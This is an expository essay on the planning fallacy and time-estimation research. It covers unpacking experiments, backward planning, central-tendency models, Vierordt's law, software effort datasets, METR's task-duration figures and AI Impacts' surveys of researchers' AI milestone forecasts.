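
### Naming the quick parts

Hadjichristidis and colleagues showed that unpacking a task can shorten an estimate, so it must do more than remind people of extra work. They gave 152 students in Trento a formatted dictionary entry for "morphology" and an unformatted copy, and asked how long they would take to make the copy match the original. Students who read no list of parts estimated 8.5 minutes on average. The average was 12.7 minutes when the instructions mentioned "special characters", which are slow to insert, and 6.2 minutes when they mentioned italics and boldface.

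After the researchers adjusted for computer skills, the three averages were 9.7, 11.5 and 6.3 minutes. The drop from mentioning italics and boldface is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), but the increase from mentioning the special characters could be. Mentioning quick parts therefore reversed the usual effect of unpacking, and the experiment gives stronger evidence for this reversal than for the usual effect.

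The explanation again comes from research on probability. In 2004 Sloman and colleagues found that people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from disease, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. This contradicts support theory. They proposed that a list narrows attention to the items on it. Listing typical items does not change the judgment, because people would have thought of them anyway. When the items are unusual, the judgment depends on how strong they are. On this account, a list of quick and unusual steps makes a task seem quick because the forecaster thinks about those steps and neglects the rest.

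For tasks that people do in a fixed order, Hadjichristidis and colleagues expected the position of a named step to matter as well. They asked students to imagine preparing for a date after a run. Some read a question that mentioned the first step, taking off their jogging clothes, and others read one that mentioned the last, putting on the clothes they had selected. People don't usually list either as a separate step. In a later experiment, the questions named taking a shower and getting dressed, which people do list. The table gives average estimates in minutes, with men and women weighted equally.

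| Named step | Unusual steps (101 students) | Typical steps (125 students) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 49.3 |
| One at the beginning | 74.5 | 65.2 |
| One at the end | 48.8 | 58.1 |

When the steps were unusual, students who read about the beginning allowed significantly more time than students who read about the end. The researchers suggest that people view a task from the step they read about and imagine what comes after it in more detail than what comes before, and that this detail makes the task seem longer. Someone who starts from the jogging clothes, with the whole task still ahead, would therefore imagine more of it in detail than someone who starts from the final outfit, when almost all of it is done.

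The students also listed the activities they had thought of. Those who had read about the final step listed more activities than those who had read about none (4.6 compared with 3.7, a difference that could be due to chance), but allowed less time for each (8.7 minutes compared with 12.9). They had judged the steps to be shorter rather than forgotten some of them.

None of the differences for typical steps was statistically significant, but Hadjichristidis and colleagues go too far in concluding that naming such steps leaves estimates unaffected. Naming a shower raised the average estimate by about a third, and naming getting dressed raised it by nearly a fifth. The sample had only 23 men, whose estimates counted for half of each average, so effects of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Oddly, "putting on the clothes and shoes" counted as an unusual step and lowered the estimate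 by 9 minutes, while "getting dressed" counted as a typical one and raised it by 9, though the two describe almost the same activity. Chance could explain either change.

These experiments measured only the length of estimates. The students didn't do the formatting or go on the dates, so nobody knows which group's estimates were most accurate. Hadjichristidis and colleagues chose the parts for them, whereas Kruger and Evans let people make their own lists. People who write their own lists will probably include the slow steps as well as the quick ones, but a list from a contractor, or from a colleague who wants approval for a project, may leave out the slow ones.

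### When dividing a task changes nothing

In a series of experiments on time prediction published in 1997, Byram tried to lengthen people's estimates by dividing a task into parts, but this had no effect. She also asked people to consider possible problems or surprises, and this didn't change their predictions either.

Reviewers disagree about another 1997 study, in which Connolly and Dean compared estimates of the effort needed for whole software-writing tasks with estimates built up from their parts. Wiese and colleagues list it among the failures. Roy et al. list it among the studies in which division lengthened estimates, and add that this helped because people had underestimated. Both may be partly right, since division can lengthen an estimate without making it reliable, but at least one description is incomplete. Roy et al. also cite Jørgensen's 2004 study of professional software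 estimates as finding no effect.

A 2021 survey experiment also failed to support the hypothesis that unpacking reduces the planning fallacy. Online workers were randomly assigned to two groups, one of which unpacked a to-do list. The null result doesn't prove that unpacking has no effect, but it suggests that the procedure is less dependable than the experiments on Christmas shopping and dates might imply.

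Distance in time may explain some of the failures. Moher tested this in five studies (*Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, 2012) and found that unpacking lengthened estimates less for tasks in the distant future than for tasks coming up soon. Moher's explanation is that people think about distant tasks abstractly. Someone planning to move house next week thinks of boxes, keys and a van, while someone planning to move in two years thinks of living somewhere new, which is harder to divide into steps. This makes unpacking less useful for large projects, which usually end far in the future and are also the ones people most often finish late.

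A preliminary result suggests that the effect also depends on what kind of uncertainty people see in a task. In a conference poster, *Completion Time Estimates Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty*, Carney and Ülkümen (2023) distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge or skill (as with a trivia question), from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance (as with a coin toss). Most projects involve both.

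In their first study, 303 online workers described an upcoming project, estimated how many days and how many steps it would take, and rated both kinds of uncertainty. Projects with more steps had longer estimates if they seemed to depend heavily on chance, but shorter estimates if they seemed to depend heavily on knowledge. However, people chose their own projects, so those with more steps may have differed in many other ways.

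In the second study, an experiment, 1,150 online workers read an article that presented cooking as either a game of chance or a game of skill, then estimated how long a recipe would take. The recipe gave the same information in either 5 long steps or 15 short ones. The 15-step version lengthened estimates only among people who had read that cooking was a game of chance. Carney and Ülkümen suggest that these people saw each additional step as another opportunity for something to go wrong, while people who thought of cooking as a skill may have found the detailed instructions more helpful.

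The difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.04). If the result holds up, it could help explain why unpacking fails in some experiments. But neither study measured how long the tasks actually took, so the result doesn't show whether the estimates were accurate. People also may not know which kind of uncertainty a project involves.

### Planning in detail, forwards and backwards

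Listing the steps of a task can also make people more optimistic if the list becomes a plan. In a 2003 study by Buehler and Griffin, people who had to plan a project in detail became even more biased. One of the projects was Christmas shopping. According to the essay *Planning Fallacy*, people who were only asked when they would finish their shopping expected, on average, to be done four days before Christmas. Those who planned in detail expected to finish earlier, but both groups finished about three days before Christmas.

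Kruger and Evans also asked about Christmas shopping, and a list of recipients made estimates longer. The list shows a shopper how much there is to do, whereas a plan of where and when to buy each gift describes only successful trips, without crowded car parks or sold-out shops. Other experiments by Buehler and his colleagues fit this interpretation. Thinking about a task in concrete detail lengthened predictions when people focused on obstacles and shortened them when people focused on their plans.

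Wiese and colleagues tested backward planning, which might avoid this problem. In backward planning, a person starts with the last step before the goal and works back to the present. In four experiments, people listed the steps of a project in this order, in the usual forward order, or in any order they liked. Then they predicted when they would finish. The table shows how long before the deadline they expected to finish.

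| Project | Backward | Forward | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined date | 31.0 minutes | 42.9 minutes | 44.9 minutes |
| Imagined school paper | 2.25 days | 3.44 days | 3.79 days |
| Students' own projects | 2.77 days | 3.87 days | 4.03 days |
| Online workers' own projects | 2.57 days | 4.11 days | 3.33 days |

In every experiment, people who planned backwards expected to finish later than the other two groups combined, but planning backwards had no reliable effect on how many hours of work they predicted. Unpacking, by contrast, mostly affected estimates of how long the work itself would take. Backward planning seems to make people allow for delays outside the work itself, such as interruptions and late starts. In the first two experiments, those who planned backwards thought that obstacles were more likely or that their plan would be harder to keep. They listed more steps only in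 the first experiment, so longer lists can't be the main reason they predicted later finish dates.

Only the fourth experiment recorded when people finished. Among those who completed their projects, people who had planned forwards finished 1.93 days later than they had predicted, people who had chosen their own order finished 1.21 days later, and people who had planned backwards finished 0.18 days later.

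Slightly more than half of this improvement came from finishing sooner, although Wiese and colleagues attribute it to less optimistic predictions. Compared with everyone else, people who planned backwards predicted a finish 0.66 days closer to the deadline and actually finished about 0.75 days further ahead of it. Neither difference was significant on its own among the people who finished, so the split is uncertain. Still, backward planning may have helped people do the project as well as predict when they would finish it.

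The same experiment also shows a limit of listing steps. All three groups had to write out the steps of their projects before predicting when they would finish, and the group that listed them in the ordinary order was the most optimistic. Every group made a list, so this group might have been even more optimistic without one. But even after writing down every step, its members finished projects due within two weeks almost two days later than they had predicted.

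## Statistical models and records of real work

In many of the experiments so far, people allowed too much time for short tasks and too little for long ones. Rounding, anchoring and biased memory could each cause this pattern. But it would also appear if people made no mistakes and just couldn't tell exactly how long a task would take, so the pattern alone doesn't establish a bias.

### A forecaster who makes no mistakes

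Imagine an office worker whose tasks typically take 60 minutes, though some take far less and others far more. Before each task she forms a rough impression of its length. Her impressions are right on average but often wrong in the particular case, so a sensible estimate combines the impression with what she knows about her tasks in general:

log estimate = m + w(s − m)

Here m is the mean log duration of her tasks, s is the log duration her impression suggests, and w is the weight the impression deserves. A perfect impression deserves a weight of 1. A worthless one deserves 0, and she should then answer "60 minutes" every time. If log durations and errors both follow a bell curve, the best weight is

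w = variance of true log durations ÷ (variance of true log durations + variance of errors in the impressions).

As a hypothetical example, suppose w is 0.6, which would be the right weight if about two thirds of her tasks took between 20 minutes and 3 hours and about two thirds of her impressions were within a factor of 2.5 of the truth. Her typical estimate for a 5-minute task is then 60 × (5 ÷ 60)^0.6, or about 13.5 minutes, and her typical estimate for a 10-hour task is about 4 hours. She overestimates the short task and underestimates the long one, each by a factor of more than two.

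But she would do worse if she tried to correct this. A task that looks as if it will take 5 minutes may really be that short, or it may be a longer task that looks easy. Longer tasks are much more common in her job, so it makes sense to allow more than 5 minutes. If she reported her raw impressions, her typical error would be a factor of about 2.5. Combining them with her knowledge of how long her tasks usually take reduces it to about 2.

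This pull towards the middle of the range is called central tendency. It applies to any uncertain quantity, which may explain why the usual pattern reversed when students in the experiment Fradera describes estimated pages instead of minutes.

### Sorting by estimate

Suppose a researcher has a record of the worker's estimates and actual times. If the researcher groups the tasks by actual time, the familiar pattern appears, with short tasks overestimated and long ones underestimated. The pattern disappears if the same tasks are grouped by estimate. Some of the tasks that the worker estimated at 13.5 minutes took 5 minutes and others took 40, but they typically took 13.5, because her estimate already allowed for the unreliability of her impressions. Likewise, the tasks that she estimated at 4 hours typically took 4 hours.

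Chance can also make short jobs look overestimated and long jobs look underestimated. Suppose a hundred identical jobs are each estimated at 60 minutes, and by chance half take 30 minutes and half take 120. If we sort them by actual time, the 30-minute jobs appear overestimated by a factor of two and the 120-minute jobs underestimated by the same factor, even though nothing distinguished them in advance.

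How to sort the tasks depends on the question. A manager deciding how far to trust an estimate should look at earlier tasks with similar estimates, since nobody knows the actual time yet. A psychologist studying how people judge tasks of different lengths should compare lengths chosen by the experimenter. The manager shouldn't rely on the psychologist's result, because although people may overestimate tasks that turn out to be short, it doesn't follow that a short estimate is probably too long.

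If the worker relies too heavily on her impressions, her short estimates will tend to be too short and her long ones too long. In the extreme case, where she reports her raw impressions, tasks she estimates at 5 minutes will typically take 13.5 minutes.

### Adding optimism

So far the worker has had no bias. Now suppose she is also optimistic and divides every estimate by 1.3.

| Actual time | Typical estimate without optimism | Typical estimate with optimism |
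|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 39.6 minutes | 30.5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 46.2 minutes |
| 10 hours | 4.0 hours | 3.1 hours |

She still overestimates the 5-minute task, although she is equally optimistic about every task. The point where overestimation turns into underestimation moves from 60 minutes to

60 ÷ 1.3^(1 ÷ (1 − w)) = 60 ÷ 1.3^2.5 ≈ 31 minutes.

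If her typical task took 10 minutes instead of 60, the crossing would be at about 5 minutes. If it took 60 but her impressions were reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.8, the crossing would be at about 16. Because the crossing depends on both typical task length and the reliability of impressions, the two-minute boundary in one experiment and the accurate half-hour estimates in another could both come from people with the same degree of optimism.

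Grouping tasks by estimate separates the optimism from the central tendency. The tasks in every group would take, on average, 1.3 times their estimate.

The model could also explain why practice turned overestimates into underestimates among the students who folded paper rabbits. If practice makes a person's impressions more reliable, raising w from 0.6 to 0.9, and optimism stays the same, the typical estimate for a 10-minute task falls from 15.8 minutes to 9.2. Practice would have removed most of the central tendency but not the optimism. This explanation doesn't assume that memory is biased, but it doesn't account for the optimism.

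Central tendency could also produce the segmentation effect. Even if the worker is not optimistic, she would estimate about 4 hours for a 10-hour task, but her estimates for ten one-hour parts would add up to 10 hours.

The model doesn't fit every result, though. Students allowed more time for making three paper rabbits than other students allowed for LEGO and colouring tasks that took more than twice as long. A pull towards one middle value can make these estimates too similar, but it can't reverse their order. The two groups must have had different expectations or differed in some other way.

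### Vierordt's law and the order of the trials

The idea that people combine a noisy impression with an expectation also explains Vierordt's law. *The origin of Vierordt's law* (Glasauer and Shi, 2021) traces the law to the way Vierordt ran his experiment. His assistant marked an interval with two clicks, and Vierordt, who was usually the only participant, clicked a third time when he thought an equal interval had passed. On average, his intervals were 14.7% too long when the original lasted about 0.2 seconds and 8.1% too short when it lasted almost 9 seconds. The error disappeared at about 2.25 seconds.

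The assistant chose the intervals in no particular order. Gustav Fechner, who had developed the method a few years earlier, took the magnitudes in increasing or decreasing order and repeated each one ten times before moving to the next. The difference seems to matter, because when the psychologist Woodrow tested a single interval per day in 1930, with 50 repetitions, he found no consistent tendency to overestimate short intervals or underestimate long ones.

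Glasauer and Shi explain this with a version of the formula above in which the expectation changes after every trial:

new expectation = old expectation + k × (latest impression − old expectation)

Again the calculation uses logarithms, and k is a number between 0 and 1. If the next interval is similar to the last one, the expectation is close to correct and adds little error. If an interval of a quarter of a second follows one of eight seconds, the expectation is far too long and makes the estimate too long as well. In random order, short intervals usually follow longer ones and long intervals usually follow shorter ones, so the errors produce Vierordt's law. When Glasauer and Shi simulated the same intervals in steadily increasing or decreasing order, the average errors fell below 0.2%.

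They then tested this with 14 volunteers, who held down a key to reproduce intervals of 0.4 to 1.9 seconds. Each volunteer did two sessions with the same 400 intervals, one in random order and one in which the length changed gradually from one interval to the next. The researchers measured central tendency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the same answer whatever the interval). The average was 0.447 in random order and 0.092 when the intervals changed gradually.

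Glasauer and Shi conclude that an unnatural experimental protocol causes Vierordt's law, but in their own experiment a gradual order greatly reduced the effect without removing it. Their model had predicted an average of only 0.011 for the gradual order, and they suggest that some volunteers also took account of the whole range of intervals. In a comment on the study, the researcher Ladislas Nalborczyk argues that randomization protects experiments from some biases but can itself create effects unrelated to the mental process under study.

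It's unclear how much of this applies to tasks, because the people in the task experiments didn't reproduce hundreds of intervals in random order. Many, like the Canadian students who searched displays, did only one task, so their expectation had to come from somewhere else, perhaps the announced time limit.

When people did several tasks, the order may well have mattered, as it seemed to with the toy castle. Anchoring on the previous task and central tendency may therefore be the same process in these experiments.

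Block and Gruber (2014), in *Time perception, attention, and memory*, describe a study by Yarmey of ordinary activities that lasted from four seconds to more than an hour. People overestimated the short ones and slightly underestimated the long ones. The pattern was stronger for activities whose length varies, such as waiting to use a cash machine, than for predictable ones, such as riding the subway for one stop. This would be expected if people rely more on a general expectation when they know less about the particular case. Block and Gruber suggest that Vierordt's law might reflect central tendency, which also appears when people judge how likely various causes of death are.

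So there is good evidence that people overestimate some short tasks, but little reason to think they perceive short durations as long in general.

### One questionnaire, two opposite patterns

The software researcher Derek Jones came across a striking example of the effect of sorting, which he describes in a blog post, *A surprising retrospective task estimation dataset* (2024). A team including the psychologists Balcı and Grondin had asked 24,494 people how long they had just spent on a questionnaire. The participants hadn't known that this question was coming, and they had noted the time at the start and the end. The team fitted the line

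estimate = 2 × actual^0.73,

with both times in minutes. Jones usually predicts actual times from estimates, so he fitted the line the other way round and got

actual = 4 × estimate^0.6.

He had expected an exponent greater than 1, because solving the team's equation for the actual time gives an exponent of about 1.4. The table shows what the two fitted lines imply for a short, a medium and a long time.

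| Time | Typical estimate by people who took this long | Typical time taken by people who gave this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 18 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 47 minutes |

People who took 5 minutes overestimated, but people who answered "5 minutes" underestimated. At 60 minutes, both patterns reversed. Both lines can hold because estimates were only loosely related to actual times. The exponents 0.73 and 0.6 multiply to 0.44, which for lines fitted this way is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for.

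Both ways of sorting show underestimation at 20 minutes, the most common answer. That result is better evidence than those at either end of the table that people remembered the questionnaire taking less time than it did, although it concerns memory rather than prediction.

Jones argues that neither line is the right test for bias, since each assumes that one of the two quantities contains no noise. When he assumed equal noise in both, the fitted line implied that people underestimated the shortest times the most, the reverse of Vierordt's law. But nobody has measured how much noise each quantity contains, so the assumption may be wrong.

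### Do large projects overrun more?

Research on project costs has the same problem. The usual measure of an overrun is

percent overrun = 100 × (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost.

Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012), in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error*, compared studies with conflicting results on whether larger projects have larger overruns. Overruns consistently increased with size in the studies that measured size by actual cost, but decreased or stayed the same in those that measured it by estimated cost.

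Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the imperfect correlation between estimated and actual costs. A project that goes badly becomes expensive, so sorting by actual cost puts more of the unlucky projects among the large ones. Sorting by estimated cost puts more projects whose estimates happened to be too high in that group, which makes large projects seem to overrun less. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the observational studies, whichever way they sort projects, aren't reliable evidence that size biases estimates.

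The dispute continued after their paper. Lorentzen and Osmundsen (2017), in *Cost overruns on petroleum projects*, list two studies that found larger overruns on larger projects, two that found smaller overruns, and two that found no significant effect. They propose that size has two real but opposing effects, because larger projects are more diversified but also more complex. That is plausible, but testing it would require a measure of size that doesn't depend on how the project went, such as the length of a road or the number of wells.

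Jørgensen and colleagues consider controlled experiments more robust. These experiments suggest that underestimation does increase with task size, but they cover only small tasks. In an experiment, the researcher can decide in advance who gets the longer task. When students proofread either 3 or 13 pages, for example, both groups included lucky and unlucky students, so sorting by outcome can't explain why overestimation shrank for the longer text. Central tendency could still explain it, because the students knew only roughly how long proofreading takes.

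Some of the earlier evidence is weaker than these comparisons. The line fitted to the paper-counting and spell-checking results predicts the log ratio from the actual time, which is also part of the log ratio. Someone who happens to work slowly therefore has a longer actual time and a lower log ratio, which tilts the line downwards. The recount of 35 published comparisons also sorted tasks by actual length, but each comparison was an average over many people, so individual luck mattered less. The thesis study isn't affected, because it compared the average prediction with the average outcome and didn't sort the students.

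### Ten years of software tasks

Software in Partnership (SiP), a company that wrote insurance software for clients in London, asked its staff to estimate each task and record the hours they worked on it. These hours measure task duration, not completion time. Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, analysed about 10,100 estimates that 22 people made between 2004 and 2014. Cullum had run the company. Most tasks involved one developer, who estimated their own work.

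The line they fitted was

actual hours = 1.1 × estimated hours^0.87.

Estimates under about two hours tended to be too short, and longer ones too long. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but it conflicts with the equation and the rest of the discussion. Tasks estimated at one hour took 1.1 hours by the geometric mean, which is the average on a log scale. Tasks estimated at 100 hours took 38 hours.

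The tasks here are sorted by estimate, which is why the pattern looks like the reverse of the one in the psychology experiments. Jones and Cullum don't give a line for tasks sorted by actual time, but its exponent can be calculated. The two exponents multiply to the share of variation explained, just over 0.70, so the other exponent is about 0.70 ÷ 0.87, or 0.80. A task that took ten times as long as another would have had an estimate only about six times as long. Sorted by actual time, the SiP data show the familiar tendency for estimates to be relatively long for short tasks and relatively short for long ones.

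Other software data show a similar pattern. According to *What is known about software effort estimation in 2021* (2021), another of Jones's posts, the exponent for actual time is usually about 0.9 and the line often explains about half of the variation. One of these data sets, CESAW, covers 61,817 tasks from 45 projects (Jones and Nichols, *The CESAW dataset*, 2021).

| Data | Exponent when predicting actual time from the estimate | Exponent when predicting the estimate from actual time |
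|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| SiP | 0.87 | about 0.80 |
| Software data sets in the 2021 post | about 0.9 | about 0.56 |

All of the exponents are below 1. In the middle column, this means that short estimates tend to be relatively short and long estimates relatively long. In the last column, it means that short tasks tend to get relatively long estimates and long tasks relatively short ones. Jones wrote in *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) that developers underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones. A reader objected that this contradicts Vierordt's law, but the two are compatible because Jones sorted tasks by estimate and the law concerns actual durations.

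In the office worker's formula, the SiP developers gave their impressions a weight of about 0.8 when 0.7 would have been right. They adjusted towards the middle, but slightly too little. Jones and Cullum offer more specific explanations. People may spend too little time studying a short task to notice its difficulties, and a brief interruption takes up a large fraction of a short task's time. Cullum also says that the company learned to promise less than it could deliver and generally added 5 to 20% to its estimates, but that is too little to explain why 100-hour estimates were more than twice the typical time taken.

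The crossing point differed between projects. When Jones and Cullum allowed for this, they got

actual hours = 0.9 × estimated hours^0.86 × project effect,

with project effects from 0.6 to 1.5. At 1.5 the crossing is at about 8.5 hours, so nearly all of a day's estimates would be too short. At 0.6 it is at less than a minute, so practically every estimate would be too long. Even within one company, a rule about which tasks people underestimate would fail when they moved from one project to another.

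Whether estimates look accurate also depends on the choice of average. Tasks estimated at one hour had a median time of exactly one hour, but a mean of 1.36 hours, because a few took much longer.

### Allowing for noise in the estimates

In *Modelling estimate/actual including uncertainty in the estimate* (2024), Jones asks whether the SiP pattern would still hold if the analysis allowed for noise in the estimates. To measure this noise, he used a study in which seven people estimated the same six tasks twice over three months without being told that the tasks were repeated. On average, their second estimates differed from their first by about 55%.

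With that amount of noise, the exponent for the SiP data rises from 0.87 to 1.03, and with slightly more noise, to 1.07. The size pattern nearly disappears, which suggests that the developers' underlying idea of a task's length was roughly proportional to the time it took. Jones cautions that the noise figure comes from a single experiment. Its seven participants, who estimated other tasks, may have been more or less consistent than SiP's staff.

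This correction is useful to a psychologist who wants to know what developers believe about tasks of different sizes. A manager should still use the original line, because if 100-hour estimates have typically turned out far too long, the next one probably is too, even if the cause is noise rather than bias.

### When people write down their own times

SiP's records also contain a suspicious number of exact estimates. In *Over/under estimation factor for 'most estimates'* (2022), Jones counts 8,252 separate tasks, of which 30% took longer than estimated, 33% took less time, and 37% took exactly the estimated time. The estimates that missed were typically off by a factor of about two, which makes it hard to believe that so many others were exactly right.

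The likely cause is how they recorded their time. SiP's software had a timer, but staff often forgot to start or stop it, so they usually entered their hours at the end of the day. They also had to account for seven hours every day. A developer who can't remember whether a job took 50 minutes or 70 may well enter the estimated hour. According to *Rounding in reported task implementation time*, 44% of the 1,525 tasks with one-hour estimates had a recorded time of exactly one hour. For estimates of a few hours, about 90% of the recorded times fell on a quarter-hour mark, compared with the roughly 7% expected if times were spread evenly over the minutes of the hour.

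*When task time measurements are not reported by developers* describes 28,000 hours of activity by 144 professional developers, which their programming software logged to the second. The analysis divided this activity into sessions, ending one at any gap of more than about ten minutes. Neither the sessions' durations nor their start and end times peaked at round numbers. A session isn't the same as a task, and there were no estimates to compare the durations with, but the result suggests that the round numbers at SiP come from reporting rather than from how developers work.

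If developers record their estimates as the actual times, the estimates will seem more accurate than they were. The correlation between estimated and actual time will also be too high, which pushes both exponents towards 1 and hides part of the size pattern. The distortion is greatest for short tasks. Someone who allows 15 minutes for a 5-minute job and then records 15 minutes has overestimated by a factor of three, but the record shows no error.

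The exact matches also undermine one of Jones and Cullum's results. They fitted a line to the median actual time for each estimate and got

actual hours = 1.0 × estimated hours^1.0,

which seems to show that developers were right at every size. But if 30% of tasks took longer than estimated and 33% took less, the median falls among the 37% recorded as exact. The result may therefore mainly reflect how people filled in their timesheets.

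*Detailed management data on 1,211 software projects* (2026) introduces a larger data set that could help. It contains estimates and actual times for 679,904 tasks, about a tenth of them from CESAW. Jones's first analysis covers project size and staffing, not how errors vary with task length. Anyone who studies those errors should report results for both ways of sorting and check how many actual times match their estimates exactly.

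### Task times for testing AI systems

METR, which ran the trial of AI coding tools, also measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, so it needs to know how long those tasks take people. Some of the tasks come from its HCAST collection, which covers software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR recorded professionals' screens while they attempted a selection of the HCAST tasks. The professionals earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others.

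METR used 286 successful runs out of about 460 attempts and set each task's duration to the geometric mean of its successful run times. Where nobody had succeeded, it used an estimate. *Think Fast* (2026), which uses the public part of HCAST, describes these estimates as forecasts by the task's creator.

Durations compiled in this way can't show whether experts overestimate short tasks, because the tasks with only a forecast have no measured time to check the forecast against. Researchers would need forecasts for the tasks that people completed. Even then, leaving out failed runs could make the forecasts look too long, since people who would have needed much more time may have given up.

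It is also unclear whether the forecasts are too long or too short. Central tendency does not imply that METR's figures for long tasks are too low, because METR knows these tasks only by their forecasts. When tasks are sorted by forecast, a forecaster who adjusts correctly towards the middle shows no bias. If task creators resemble SiP's developers, their longest forecasts would be too long. But METR uses forecasts only for tasks that nobody completed, and those may have been harder than their creators expected. In that case the forecasts could be too short.

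*Think Fast* gives every HCAST task a range from 0.7 to 1.5 times its central figure to allow for errors. That range may be reasonable for an average of several measured runs, but it looks narrow for a forecast. Even when estimating their own work, SiP's developers were typically off by a factor of two when they missed.

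## Surveys that ask AI researchers for milestone dates

The people who created METR's tasks had to forecast how long someone would spend on a defined piece of work, but researchers who forecast when AI will reach a milestone have no such work to picture. The date depends on what many laboratories attempt, how much money they have and which ideas work, and most of the forecasters will play no part in reaching the milestone.

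AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers about milestone dates in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the third survey, answered in October 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, almost all of the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so changes in the answers are unlikely to come from changes in the wording.

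### How the surveys ask for a date

Half of the respondents received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated how likely the milestone was by the end of each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers for a milestone and then averaged the curves. They report the year in which the average curve reaches 50% as the milestone's date.

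A minority of respondents can greatly shift the date at which the combined curve reaches 50%, and that date isn't the typical respondent's answer. The researchers entered "never" as 100 million years. If one respondent in five answers "never", the other four must give an average probability of 62.5% before the combined curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgment.

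A 50% date also differs from a student's best estimate for a thesis. Even if forecasters judge the odds perfectly, about half of their milestones will arrive after the 50% date, so one late milestone is not a sign of the planning fallacy.

The surveys also define milestones unusually, by when AI could reach them. For 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, they asked when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. For the larger milestones, they told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". A milestone could therefore be feasible for years before anyone attempts it. These definitions exclude late starts and idle weeks, which probably made many of the thesis students late.

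The main explanations of the planning fallacy are hard to apply to these forecasts. The memory-bias account depends on people remembering how long a similar task took, but nobody has seen machines take over all human work before. The inside view involves planning out the task, and respondents had little time to do that in a survey that took an estimated 16 minutes. Experience, measured by years in the field or number of citations, had no significant effect on when respondents expected machines to surpass people at every task, although each group in these comparisons had only 36 to 65 people.

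### Every task and every occupation

The largest contrast in the 2023 survey is between the dates given for two descriptions of nearly the same event. Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups had to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor.

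In every survey, respondents have given a later date for machines doing every occupation better than people than for machines doing every task better. The date for occupations should be hardly later, if at all, because occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its 1,580 respondents gave 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account.

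| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Years away at the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 45 and 122 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 38 and 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 and 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 18 and 74 | 4.1 |

Between 2022 and 2024 the gap shrank from 104 years to 56, but the ratio stayed close to four. If respondents thought occupations needed a fixed extra time after tasks, such as a few decades to build enough robots, the gap should have stayed about the same. The steady ratio seems more consistent with respondents answering one question in two ways, though faster progress could also shorten a real delay.

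In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether the researchers really expect AI to do everything better than people and then go unused for several generations. Slow adoption would be the natural reason for such a delay, but the survey's instructions exclude it. Some respondents may have allowed for it anyway.

### What the second group did first

Before the group with the occupation question gave a date for all occupations, they estimated when AI could fully automate four specific ones: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and give a date for that. The group with the task question was not first asked about a similar list.

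This resembles unpacking, which should also produce a later date. But four occupations are a tiny part of all human work, and respondents already know about jobs like surgery. Asking for one of the last occupations to be automated probably matters more, because it directs attention to the hardest case, much as mentioning special characters directed the students in Trento to the slow part of formatting a document.

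The date a respondent gives for one occupation also sets a lower limit on the date for all of them. If laboratories work on all occupations at once, the dates don't add up as hours of work do, and the overall date is that of the last occupation to become automatable. Someone who has just written that one occupation will take 80 years can't sensibly answer 60 for all of them. The same logic applies to the question about all tasks, but respondents who got that question may never have thought about the last task.

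The changes between 2022 and 2023 are consistent with this explanation. Among respondents who received fixed probabilities, the average time until a 50% chance (excluding the most extreme answers) fell by similar amounts for the last occupation (32 years) and all occupations (38 years), but by only 12 years for every task. But the margins of error are wide (5 to 59 years for the last occupation), and any answers about distant dates might move together.

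Respondents most often put occupations like their own among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical work received 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. People may see more of the difficulties in work they know well, or they may think highly of it.

Several other differences could have contributed to the gap, so it can't count as a test of unpacking:

- Only the task question came with the instruction to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents who dated all occupations were free to allow for wars or bans, which would make their dates later. (If people neglect mishaps when they forecast, as Kahneman and Tversky held, the instruction may have changed little.)
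- "Occupation" may bring to mind responsibility, trust and dealing with colleagues, which a list of tasks leaves out.
- For respondents who received fixed periods, the longest was 40 years in the task question and 50 in the others. AI Impacts introduced this difference by mistake in an earlier survey and kept it for consistency.
- The date for all occupations lies far beyond 50 years, so it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curves and on how many people answered "never".

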